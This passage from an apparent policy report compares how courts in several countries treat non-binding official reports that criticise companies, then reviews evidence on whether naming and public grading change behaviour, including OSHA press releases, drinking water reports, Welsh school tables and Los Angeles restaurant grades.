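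French courts limit the burden of these extra cases mainly by reviewing many statements lightly. Sée criticises the Conseil d'État for admitting cases generously but reviewing them only superficially, in *Recours contre un acte de droit souple*, a commentary on a November 2016 ruling that arose from a television message about Down's syndrome.

The Conseil d'État refused to hear a digital industry association's complaint about an act of the broadcasting regulator, because nothing suggested that the act would significantly influence anyone's behaviour. But in July 2016 the court let the energy company GDF Suez challenge the energy regulator's non-binding communication, which other companies in the sector used as a reference.

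### L.B. v. Hungary

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. In *L.B. v. Hungary* (2023) it considered a Hungarian law that required the tax authority to publish online the name and home address of anyone who had owed more than 10 million forints (about €28,000) in tax for over 180 days.

Hungarian courts had found that L.B. withdrew about €2 million from the account of a company he had founded, paid no income tax on it and produced fabricated invoices. He owed about €625,000 in tax, plus a fine and interest. In 2021 a panel of the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint by five votes to two. The Grand Chamber, the court's most senior panel, reversed this by fifteen votes to two and held that Hungary had violated his right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

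The judges did not object in principle to naming tax debtors. They accepted that a list might deter non-payment and could warn potential business partners. Of 34 countries surveyed, 21 allowed or required some publication of this kind, though only eight disclosed home addresses. Countries therefore had wide discretion, but they had to show they had weighed the public interest against the harm to the people named.

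Hungary could not show this. It already published a separate list of people whom inspectors had found to owe large amounts of tax. When Parliament added the new list in 2006, it apparently did not assess whether the old one had changed anybody's behaviour or why it was not enough. It did not consider whether deterrence required a home address, what strangers might do with one, or that anyone in the world could read the list online and republish it. The tax authority could not make up for these omissions, because the law did not allow it to leave anybody off the list.

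Judge Kūris agreed that Hungary had violated Article 8 but thought the majority's reasoning was unsound. The majority had faulted the parliamentary debate, not the list itself, so in theory Hungary could pass the same law again after a better debate. The criticism is fair, but legislators who have to explain why the list should include home addresses may well decide to leave them out. The European Court of Human Rights awarded L.B. €20,000 for legal costs but nothing for distress, because it considered the ruling sufficient redress.

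The L.B. ruling helps companies much less than individuals because it depends on privacy and personal data, and a company has no home life. The court has applied Article 8 to searches of company premises, but the judges in L.B. noted that purely financial information does not merit special protection. They also repeated that people cannot use Article 8 to complain of a loss of reputation that was a foreseeable result of their own conduct. An executive named in a regulator's report has a better argument than the company, especially if the report includes personal details that readers do not need.

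The court's questions are still useful to anyone drafting a law on corporate reports. Legislators could record why existing measures are not enough, which details the public needs and how long those details should stay online. German companies can already insist on a time limit under their freedom to do business, without relying on privacy.

### Publication after ignored guidance in Japan

Japanese officials often ask a company to change its conduct without ordering it to. Nobody has a legal duty to follow this "administrative guidance", but many statutes and local ordinances let officials publish the names of those who refuse. Official publication in general is called *kōhyō*. In a study of publication as a sanction, the legal scholar Amamoto (2012) distinguishes naming those who refuse from issuing weather forecasts and consumer warnings, which officials publish only to inform. A notice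 about ignored guidance also looks like information, but officials use it only against those who did not comply.

According to Doi (2020), most Japanese scholars think officials need a statute behind them if they publish in order to punish or coerce, but not if they publish for other reasons. But one notice can serve both kinds of purpose. For example, a notice that a care home has too few nurses informs families and also puts pressure on the owner.

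To have a Japanese court annul or forbid publication, a company normally has to show that the publication is a "disposition" (*shobun*), an official act that directly determines somebody's rights or duties. This test is close to the American requirement of final agency action, and publication usually fails both because it does not directly determine rights or duties. Amamoto discusses exceptional cases in which publication might qualify. The issue could also arise under Japan's AI Promotion Act, which has no penalties.

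An audit firm tested the rule after the Certified Public Accountants and Auditing Oversight Board inspected the firm. The board cannot discipline auditors itself, but it can recommend that the Financial Services Agency do so. In June 2017 it recommended disciplining the firm and announced the recommendation to the press and on its website. The firm argued that this publication was an unlawful disposition that would irreparably harm its business, and asked for an order to end the publication. The Tokyo High Court (2018) dismissed the firm's appeal.

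Other attempts to block or remove official notices have also failed. In 2006 inspectors in Tochigi prefecture found that a care home for the elderly did not meet the staffing standard of one nurse or carer for every three residents. The governor recommended changes. The operator sought a provisional order to stop the governor from publishing that it had not complied, but the court of first instance refused, as Amamoto recounts in a case note. In 2016 a Tokyo court rejected a claim by two former directors of a company that had broken the law on commercial email. They wanted ministries to delete the online notices about it, which they said damaged their reputations (Amamoto 2022).

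### The radish sprouts

Japanese companies have done better when they sued for damages. In July 1996 more than 6,000 schoolchildren in the city of Sakai fell ill from E. coli O157, a dangerous strain of gut bacteria. On 7 August the health minister, Naoto Kan, presented an interim report at a press conference. Investigators could neither confirm nor rule out that white radish sprouts from a particular farm had caused the outbreak. Shops all over the country took radish sprouts off their shelves, including those from other farms. Kan later ate raw sprouts in front of reporters, but sales did not recover.

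A growers' association and some of its members sued the state. They lost at first, but the Tokyo High Court (2003) partly reversed the ruling. It held that the minister did not need a statute to publish the report, because publishing it imposed no legal disadvantage and the fall in sales was not a legal effect. An American judge might have stopped there, but in Japan the state can still be liable for damages if officials are careless, so the court also examined the purpose, method and results of the announcement.

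The judges welcomed the ministry's decision to put consumers first. In earlier scandals over dangerous medicines, patients had accused it of keeping quiet to protect manufacturers. The judges also found the scientific conclusions reasonable, though they had doubts about parts of the investigation. No test had found the bacteria in the farm's water, soil or seeds. Only about 4.3% of its sprouts had gone to Sakai's schools, and almost no illnesses were reported from the rest.

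The judges faulted the way Kan made the announcement, because he read out an ambiguous scientific conclusion without telling consumers and shops which sprouts to avoid or what to do. He could have said that investigators suspected only the sprouts that one farm had supplied for school meals on certain days. The damage was foreseeable because the agriculture ministry had warned of the effect on growers. The judges also thought that anyone who expected the public sprout-eating to dispel the suspicion had underestimated people's intelligence.

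The state was liable even though the report was accurate and most newspapers described it correctly, because readers drew a false conclusion that the minister could have prevented. The baby carrier ruling in Maryland rested on a similar point.

The court awarded the growers very little, at most ¥1 million each (then under $9,000) for the damage to their products' reputation. It awarded nothing for lost sales, partly because it blamed much of the loss on an extreme reaction by shops, which it compared to the panic buying of toilet paper in the 1970s. It also expected the judgment to restore most of the sprouts' reputation. That seems optimistic, because the growers said that sales had still not recovered nearly seven years after the press conference.

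The farmer whose sprouts were under suspicion sued separately in Osaka. He asked for ¥52.5 million. The Osaka District Court (2002) awarded him ¥6 million, and an appeal court upheld the award in February 2004, according to The Japan Times' *Farmer to be paid for daikon smear*. That December the Supreme Court rejected the state's final appeal. Japan Today's *Top Court Rejects State Appeal in 1996 Food Poisoning Case* (2004) puts the total for all the growers and sellers at ¥22.9 million.

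Japanese courts do not award damages automatically either. Amamoto reports in another case note that in 2021 a Tokyo court dismissed an audit firm's claim that the oversight board had harmed its reputation by publishing a recommendation based on factual errors.

### The jurisdictions compared

In the table, a "bare report" is one that criticises a company without changing its legal rights or duties.

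| Jurisdiction | Can a court review a bare report? | Can a court stop publication in advance? | Are damages available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually not | Very rarely; the baby carrier case is the main exception | Rarely; the law excludes libel claims and policy decisions |
| England and Wales | Yes | Only for compelling reasons | Not merely because a report is unlawful; a libel claim is possible |
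| Australia | Yes, but the remedy may be only a declaration | Not at issue in *Ainsworth* | Not merely because the procedure was unfair |
| Germany | Yes, if it may interfere with the freedom to do business | Yes, in urgent proceedings | Possibly, if officials breached a duty |
| France | Yes, if it has notable effects or aims to change behaviour | Not at issue in the 2016 cases | Yes, if the statement was unlawful |
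| European Court of Human Rights | Yes, if it affects private life and national remedies have failed | Not at issue in *L.B.* | Possibly; L.B. received only legal costs |
| Japan | Usually only as part of a damages claim | Rarely, because publication is not normally a disposition | Yes, but the Tokyo growers got nothing for lost sales |

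## How a published finding imposes a cost

Most official findings do less damage than the press conference about Japan's radish sprouts did. A report harms a company only if people notice it, understand it, believe it and then treat the company differently. It changes the company's conduct only if managers expect that treatment and think fixing the problem is the best way to avoid it.

### Where the chain breaks

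Judith van Erp's research review, *Shaming and Compliance*, shows that the process can fail at any of these points. Journalists often ignore press releases about penalties for smaller offences, and it is hard to predict which cases they will cover. A regulator that relies on the press therefore does not control its own sanction, and a famous brand may get a headline for a minor fault while an obscure supplier with a worse record gets none.

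People who do see the finding may not understand it. Few patients can tell whether a 4% complication rate is bad for a hospital that treats unusually sick people, so someone has to make the comparison for them. People may also disbelieve the finding, especially if the company disputes it, or believe it without disapproving of what the company did. Van Erp notes that journalists sometimes portray white-collar crime as victimless or even clever.

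Disapproval does not always harm a company. Tobacco, weapons and gambling companies already have poor reputations, and the people they deal with tend to stay as long as the business is profitable.

Even a heavy loss may not lead to improvement. A company that loses its clients and investors may be unable to pay for safer equipment or more staff, and another may spend its money on its image instead. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, compared companies' behaviour before and after major violations such as oil spills. The companies did more to build their reputations afterwards, but typically not in ways that helped the people they had harmed. They aimed these efforts at consumers whatever the violation. Companies that took more environmental actions after a violation later had smaller reductions in environmental penalties.

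### When compliance pays

A simple formula describes the choice of a company that cares only about money. It complies when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers the violation and names the company, *L* is the loss that naming causes, and *C* is the cost of compliance.

In a hypothetical example, one company runs dental clinics and does not sterilise its instruments properly. Another makes paint, and solvent fumes from its factory drift over a nearby town. Each could fix its problem for £1 million, and each faces a 20% chance that a regulator will discover the problem and name the company.

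If the regulator names the dental company, patients will go elsewhere and the company will lose £10 million. Its expected loss is 20% of that, or £2 million, so it buys new sterilisers. The paint company's customers live too far from the factory to breathe the fumes. Being named would cost it only £500,000, mostly in fees for lawyers and public relations advisers. Its expected loss is £100,000, so it does nothing.

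More inspections would not change the paint company's decision. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it, the company would lose £500,000, half the cost of the repair. The damage to the townspeople's health might come to £50 million, but the company won't count that unless somebody makes it pay.

The formula assumes that the regulator never names a company that complies. Suppose careless inspectors also criticise 12% of clinics that sterilise everything correctly. New sterilisers would then cut the dental company's risk only from 20% to 12%, saving it an expected £800,000, so spending £1 million on them would no longer be worthwhile. Checking the evidence and hearing the company's reply can therefore strengthen deterrence, even though both slow publication.

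### What share prices show

Financial economists estimate *L* with event studies. They work out how a company's share price would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, on the days around an announcement, and treat any difference from the actual movement as the effect of the news. They subtract any fine and compensation and call the remainder the reputational loss, because it should reflect investors' belief that customers, suppliers and lenders will offer the company worse terms in future.

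Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used this method on British cases from January 2001 to January 2011. During those years the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. In the United States such news often comes out in pieces over several years, which makes its effect harder to measure.

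The economists began with 341 announcements, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown or other events might have moved the shares, which left 40. They estimated each company's normal share movements from about 260 earlier trading days and measured the change over three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after.

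In 26 cases the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. In 2002, for example, the FSA fined a Lloyds subsidiary £1 million for mis-selling mortgage endowment policies, and compensation came to £140 million. In the other 14 cases the misconduct had harmed third parties, meaning people who do not deal with the company. Some of these cases involved banks that had broken anti-money-laundering rules.

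| Average, as a share of the company's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Change left after subtracting both payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The small rises in the third-party cases were not statistically significant, so investors probably did not react. Fines were larger on average when third parties were the victims, so they do not explain the difference between the groups.

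Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of market value. That is about nine times the average fine but about five times the fine and compensation together, although the paper's conclusion gives the combined ratio as nine.

Part of the fall might have reflected profit that the companies would lose by giving up a lucrative practice. Armour and colleagues tested this and found no sign that losses were larger when the misconduct had clearly raised profits. The reputational loss was also unrelated to the size of the penalty. These results are encouraging for a regulator that can only publish, because they suggest that investors reacted to what they learned about the company. But the information came from bodies that could fine companies, and investors might take a report from a weaker body less seriously.

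Fourteen third-party cases are also too few to rule out a small loss. When the economists restored nearly all the listed-company cases they had dropped, the average fall in the customer and investor group shrank to 1.32%. The third-party group still showed no fall.

Pollution provides a larger test, because most of its victims are strangers to the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) asked whether violators lost more than their legal costs. They found that share values fell by amounts similar to the legal penalties, and concluded that those penalties accounted for most of the loss.

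According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the sample contained 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the economists measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Reports of allegations cut share values by an average of 1.69%. Where the penalties were known, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but its shares fell by an average of only 0.62%. When the economists left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational, but that amount was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The losses rose with the eventual fine or damages and did not depend on the type of harm.

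The sample came from one newspaper and ended before social media and most sustainable investing. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and then repeated the study with more recent cases. Share prices fell less than in the original sample, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

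Flammer (2013) also found that share prices fell on news of environmentally harmful behaviour. This is consistent with the other studies, since investors may just have been anticipating legal costs.

The pattern is very different when investors are the victims. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) estimated that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties.

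In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for third-party harm. A regulator that can only publish cannot impose penalties, so to deter a polluter it usually has to prompt someone else to impose the cost.

### Who else can react

If shareholders sell and the share price falls, raising money by issuing shares becomes more expensive for the company, and executives paid partly in shares lose money. Shareholders can also press the board to replace those executives. But judging by the pollution studies, shareholders have little financial reason to do either over harm to strangers unless they expect the company to pay for it.

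Lenders and insurers have a similar interest. A bank wants its loan repaid, so it will worry about a report if the problem could lead to ruinous damages or close a factory. An insurer that covers the paint company's liability would have to pay if the townspeople sued and won, so it has reason to read a report on the fumes even if paint buyers do not. It could raise the premium or insist on filters. If the victims have no realistic legal claim, the insurer has much less reason to care.

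Business partners may press an organization to change in order to protect their own reputations. After corruption accusations against FIFA, football's world governing body, Visa, Adidas and Coca-Cola threatened to withdraw their sponsorship unless it reformed. According to van Erp, they acted only after their own stakeholders pressured them. A company that sells components to other manufacturers may have no partner as exposed to the public.

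Workers can leave, refuse job offers or demand changes, and they have a clear reason to when the finding concerns their own safety. Their influence depends on their bargaining power. Research on OSHA press releases that van Erp reviews found that nearby workplaces improved substantially only where unions were strong. Employees who are not in danger themselves may put their jobs first.

Legislators can act against a company on behalf of people who have no dealings with it, as the Massachusetts railroads knew. Other regulators can base their own cases on a report, as the Justice Department did against Standard Oil. Both depend on officials who may have other priorities.

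A government can also refuse to buy from a company that harms strangers. It has more reason to refuse than a private customer does, because some of the people harmed are voters. In the United States, though, a ban triggered automatically by a report would probably open the report to court review.

Private lawsuits can make a company pay directly for harm to third parties. An official report may show victims what caused their injuries and save them the cost of an investigation, unless the law bars its use in damages suits, as it does with the NTSB's reports. Lawsuits are much less likely in some countries than in others. British shareholders almost never sued over the announcements that Armour and colleagues studied, which made it easier to isolate the announcements' effect.

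### Managers' concern for their standing

Companies sometimes respond even when they don't expect to lose business. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Wisconsin. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that bought health care, published QualityCounts, a report on 24 hospitals in the south of the state. It listed the hospitals in order of performance, with symbols marking results that were better or worse than expected and a coloured band over the best. The Alliance put the report in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to workers' homes.

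Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the state's other 98 general hospitals for comparison. They randomly chose some to receive a confidential report on their own performance and gave the rest no report. They dropped seven hospitals with missing data, which left 115 in the whole study.

Nine months later the researchers asked the hospitals which of seven measures they were taking to improve maternity care, the area where results varied most. Hospitals in the public report were taking 3.4 measures on average, compared with 2.5 for those with a private report and 2.0 for those with no report.

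Managers of the publicly named hospitals disliked the report more than the other managers did, and those with the worst maternity scores trusted its data least, but they still worked to improve. Managers with poor scores expected the report to hurt their hospital's public image, but managers did not generally expect it to affect market share.

*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) examined insurance claims for 2,234 hospital stays in the year before and the year after a public report rated the hospitals. Patients had not moved away from the low-rated hospitals or towards the better ones. One likely reason is that more than 85% of local doctors belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so changing hospitals would often have meant changing doctors too.

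Care still improved. Eight hospitals in the public report started with worse-than-expected maternity results, and two years later only one still had them. Among other hospitals that started badly, two-thirds of those given a private report still had poor results, as did a slightly smaller share of those given no report. Some bad scores improve by chance, but that should have happened in all three groups.

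The evidence has weaknesses. The Alliance had picked its own region, so the publicly named hospitals were not chosen at random, although the three groups looked similar at the start. In a second analysis that adjusted for hospital size, public reporting did no better than private reporting until the researchers left out one large hospital whose results had worsened. The Alliance's members also paid for care, so hospital managers may have wanted to stay on good terms with them.

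Hibbard and colleagues think that concern for reputation explains the results better than competition for patients. Managers may count embarrassment as a loss and worry about recruiting doctors and nurses later, so *L* could be larger than any fall in sales. But hospital managers live among the patients harmed by poor maternity care. The experiment doesn't show that the head of a paint company would be as concerned about their reputation in a distant town.

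The effect of a published finding on managers depends largely on whose opinion they value. Van Erp describes a study of Australian nursing homes by Makkai and Braithwaite, who found that bad press influenced managers only if it mattered to their professional peers, family, neighbours or friends. In some circles, a finding may even improve a manager's standing. Van Erp cites research which found that misconduct at Wall Street investment banks attracted clients, who took it as a sign of boldness.

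## What studies of naming and public grading have measured

Regulators usually name companies to make workplaces safer, water cleaner or hospital waits shorter, and share prices do not measure those outcomes. The effect of naming is hard to measure because regulators pick the worst performers, and some of those would have improved anyway, since a better year often follows an unusually bad one. A convincing study therefore needs a comparison group of similar organisations that nobody named, or a similar place where nobody published anything.

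### Workplace safety press releases

In May 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest, and OSHA did not announce the rule to the public. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory that owed $41,000 was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper than one that owed $39,000, although the two were probably about equally dangerous.

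Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this threshold to measure how a press release affected other workplaces. It examined later inspections of workplaces in the same sector as the penalised one and within 5 km of it, because managers there were the most likely to have seen the story in a local newspaper or trade magazine. It compared workplaces near a penalty just above the threshold with those near a penalty just below it.

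The calculation had to allow for offices that did not follow the rule. In a draft of the article, Johnson (2017) found that crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at workplaces near one that had received a penalty just above the line. If press releases caused that whole difference, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per visit (0.45 ÷ 0.26), or about 73% of the comparison group's average of 2.36.

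Johnson tried several made-up thresholds and found no effect at any. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, however close they were to the penalised one. Serious accidents also became rarer among same-sector workplaces near one with a penalty just above the real threshold. OSHA opened 47% fewer inspections there prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is less certain than the one for violations. The named workplaces seemed to improve too, but Johnson had too few repeat inspections to be confident.

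People often express the effect of a press release as a number of inspections. The draft estimated that one press release was equivalent to at least 40 inspections, while the published article estimated 210. The draft counted only workplaces within 5 km. In a later talk, Johnson (2022) included those up to 50 km away, which improved about 75% as much as they would have after their own inspection. Both totals depend on how far the news travelled, so a better guide is the 73% figure, which the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) repeats in its summary of the published article.

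Johnson's study is the research behind van Erp's point about unions. A press release prevented 3.9 violations per visit in counties where unions were relatively strong, and none where they were weak. The 3.9 figure is larger than the average number of violations in the whole comparison group, so its exact size is unreliable, but the difference between the counties is striking. Johnson's explanation is that organised workers can use a news story to demand repairs. The effect was also larger in areas with healthy local newspapers, which many places have since lost.

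### Drinking water reports

Drinking water is a good test of whether publicity works when customers cannot switch suppliers, as American households normally cannot. In 1996 Congress required water systems to give their customers a yearly report listing any violations of health standards. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, while smaller ones could print it in a newspaper or, if very small, provide it on request.

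Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the larger utilities, which had to mail their reports, cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. The most serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

The same economists and a third colleague later repeated the work for the whole country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022). They used records from 1990 to 2001 and matched systems on either side of each size limit that had similar histories of violations. Health violations fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted at least the four years they could observe. But posting the report added little that they could reliably detect. A notice in the local newspaper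 worked about as well, which does not fit the earlier emphasis on direct mail.

It is unclear why the utilities improved. They did not fear losing customers. Half of them were publicly owned, nearly all had a local monopoly, and drinking accounts for perhaps 3% of the water a household uses, so even a complete switch to bottled water would have cost them very little. Baker and colleagues found no difference between rich and poor areas, or between areas with different politics, which is evidence against the more natural explanation, political pressure. They think the utilities most likely improved because they learned about their weaknesses while compiling the report.

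If that is right, a confidential report might have done as much good. The Wisconsin hospital experiment suggests otherwise, since hospitals that received their results privately did less about them than hospitals in the public report. But hospital managers and water engineers may respond to different things.

Auditors found that states reported only about 76% of health violations to the federal database. Earlier research in Massachusetts also found that some water systems timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have had to collect paper files from more than 46,000 systems. They did check whether utilities had used extra disinfectant to kill germs, whose effects customers notice within days, at the expense of leaving more by-products that may cause cancer years later. They found no sign of this.

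These reports come from a disclosure law, so the results are better evidence about the effect of a duty to admit violations than about the effect of an official condemning a company.

### School tables and hospital stars

In 1999 Britain transferred control of schools and hospitals in Wales to a Welsh government, which allowed an unusual comparison with England. The two countries had run these services in much the same way, and funding stayed similar afterwards, but their policies on publicity diverged.

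In 2001 Wales stopped publishing tables of secondary schools' exam results, while England kept them. The economists Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change. They concluded that abolition "markedly reduced school effectiveness in Wales" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *School Report Cards Work*, 2011). The loss was almost two grades per pupil across the GCSE exams taken at 16. Schools in the top quarter of the tables were unaffected, so the tables had apparently put pressure on the others. Abolition did not reduce the segregation of pupils by ability or family income, although critics of the tables had hoped it would.

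This study is valuable because publication changed while most other things stayed the same. Both countries continued to inspect and fund their schools. However, the study compares only two countries, so any other Welsh policy that harmed exam results after 2001 would look like an effect of abolishing the tables.

The University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'* found that the effect was no larger where schools faced more competition for pupils. This fits poorly with the theory that league tables work because parents choose better schools. Head teachers may have cared about their position in the table even when they had no trouble filling places.

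*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared hospital waiting times in England and Wales after England introduced public ratings of zero to three stars in 2001. Both governments had set targets for how long patients should wait for admission. An English hospital that missed them could lose its stars, while a Welsh hospital faced no comparable consequence. By 2002 waits had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE, where Bevan worked.

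In *Does 'Naming and Shaming' Work for Schools and Hospitals?*, Bevan and Wilson (2013) combine evidence from both services to argue that naming and shaming worked in England and that the Welsh approach, which they call "trust and altruism", led to worse reported performance on the government's own main objectives.

The hospital evidence is the weaker half of that argument. Chief executives could lose their jobs over a poor star rating, and hospitals with good ratings got more freedom from central control. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the stars from the effects of dismissals and rewards.

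English hospital managers also learned to improve their reported figures through what researchers called "tail gunning". Each year they concentrated on patients who had waited so long that they might breach that year's target or the next one, and patients with much shorter waits waited longer as a result. A maximum wait is partly meant to have this effect, but it means that the fall in very long waits overstated the improvement for patients as a whole.

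The government wanted ambulance crews to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and the political scientist Christopher Hood reported in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some slower times to bring them under the limit. A regulator that publishes figures supplied by the organisations it rates gives them a reason to alter those figures, so it needs a way to check them independently.

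English schools could also inflate their results, for example by entering pupils for vocational courses that counted as several GCSEs. The researchers tested whether such tactics explained the gap with Wales that opened after 2001 and found that they did not.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with their latest hygiene inspection grade. The county already inspected restaurants, but customers had rarely seen the results. The first cards went up in January 1998.

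*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants began displaying grade cards, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. It also found that a restaurant with an A took about 5% more revenue than it would have with a B, whereas before the cards its revenue had not responded to its score. The fall in admissions is the most important result, because more generous grading could raise scores without reducing illness.

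The study became the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 places, from New York to South Korea, have introduced restaurant grades since it was published. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the public debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues came to challenge the Los Angeles finding while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They noticed that hospital admissions for food-borne illness varied so much that they would struggle to detect even a 20% fall, and they wanted to know why such a fall had been so easy to see in Los Angeles.

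Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected admissions from 1983 to 2009, along with the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. The longer records showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state in 1994. The main source appeared to be eggs from a single large ranch. By 1995, when Jin and Leslie's data began, cases were already falling, partly because of new safety rules for egg producers.

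In 1998, after Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards, reported salmonella cases per head fell by about 20% there and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, where restaurants had no grades. Los Angeles seemed to improve unusually fast when Jin and Leslie compared it with the rest of the state, but that comparison included Northern California, which had escaped the outbreak and so was not due a similar fall.

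Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original statistical model to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the model still showed a reduction in illness about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a fault in the model. Jin and Leslie had tried to rule out general changes in hospital use by comparing food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers. This comparison needs four separate trends, one for each type of illness in each place. The table shows these trends, with the rest of southern California as the comparison area. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

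| Change after January 1998 | Los Angeles | Rest of southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect of grading is the first difference minus the second, which is close to zero. The original model, however, allowed only one trend outside Los Angeles for both types of illness, which was −0.05, the average of −0.19 and +0.09. Against that average, food-borne illness in Los Angeles seems to have fallen by an extra 0.15 and other disorders to have risen by an extra 0.14. Together these give an apparent benefit of about 0.28, or roughly a quarter of admissions, even though Los Angeles and its neighbours had changed in the same way.

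When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of California but allowed for separate trends, the original estimates fell by between a third and a half. The estimated effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours instead. It also disappeared when they used the rest of the state but added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the first study had left out.

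In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They agreed that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. They also accepted that the corrected model's results were more trustworthy.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that a spillover from Los Angeles to the rest of Southern California was unlikely. San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Inspectors visited each of more than 20,000 Los Angeles restaurants only once or twice a year, so the benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually. Instead, the model estimated a reduction of the same size across the whole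 region in the first three months of 1998.

Even if grades did affect places outside Los Angeles, that would not vindicate the original study, because it assumed that nearby places were unaffected. Jin and Leslie's claim about illness therefore has no reliable support. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so it still stands that customers seemed to use the grades and that restaurants got better scores.

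The Seattle trial went ahead. Handan-Nader, Ho and Becky Elias, who managed food safety there, introduced the new ratings in different parts of King County in random order. In results published in 2018, they found no appreciable effect on food-borne illness, hospital admissions or how restaurants handled food.

The grades themselves may be part of the problem. Ho, in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which left customers with little to choose between. An inspector can avoid an argument by giving an A, since a B would cost the owner money. In New York, inspectors' scores were so inconsistent that a good score did little to predict how clean a kitchen would be at the next visit. Grading also shifted inspectors' time from more dangerous kitchens to disputes over grades.

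### Notices that few people saw

Restaurant cards reached people as they decided where to eat, but many regulators only post notices on their own websites. *Naming without Shaming* (van Erp, 2011) studied what happened when the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets published its sanctions against financial firms. Few people read the notices, so most of the firms' customers had no chance to react to them.

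An official finding can have more effect when it is published where customers will see it. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores, which the city already published elsewhere, on restaurants' Yelp pages. Showing the scores there reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with other restaurants. The researchers then added a warning only to the worst restaurants' pages, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received the warning were also less likely to get a second one. The study measured intentions on a website, which are not the same as sales.

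### Osaka's pachinko parlours

Sometimes a notice reaches its intended readers and they do the opposite of what officials want. In April 2020, the governor of Osaka asked businesses where people gathered indoors to close because of Covid-19. Some parlours for pachinko, a gambling game similar to pinball, stayed open. Under Japanese law at the time, the governor could publish their names but not fine them for refusing. He named six on 24 April.

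Some of the named parlours drew more customers. Most other parlours had closed, so the governor had in effect published a list of places where people could still play. The residents who disapproved did not gamble there, and the gamblers already knew that the parlours were ignoring the request. Several named parlours closed in the following days, but nobody has compared them with similar unnamed parlours, so it is hard to say how much the publicity contributed. In February 2021 Japan's parliament introduced fines of up to ¥300,000 for businesses that defied closure orders during an emergency.

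A publication-only regulator could make the same mistake with any product whose buyers want what the regulator objects to. For example, if the regulator published a report criticizing software for carrying out requests that competing products refuse, some readers would take that as a recommendation.

### Separating publicity from other powers

In nearly all of these cases, officials could do more than publish. The table lists the main comparisons and the officials' other powers.

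| Evidence | Comparison | Result | Other powers |
|---|---|---|---|
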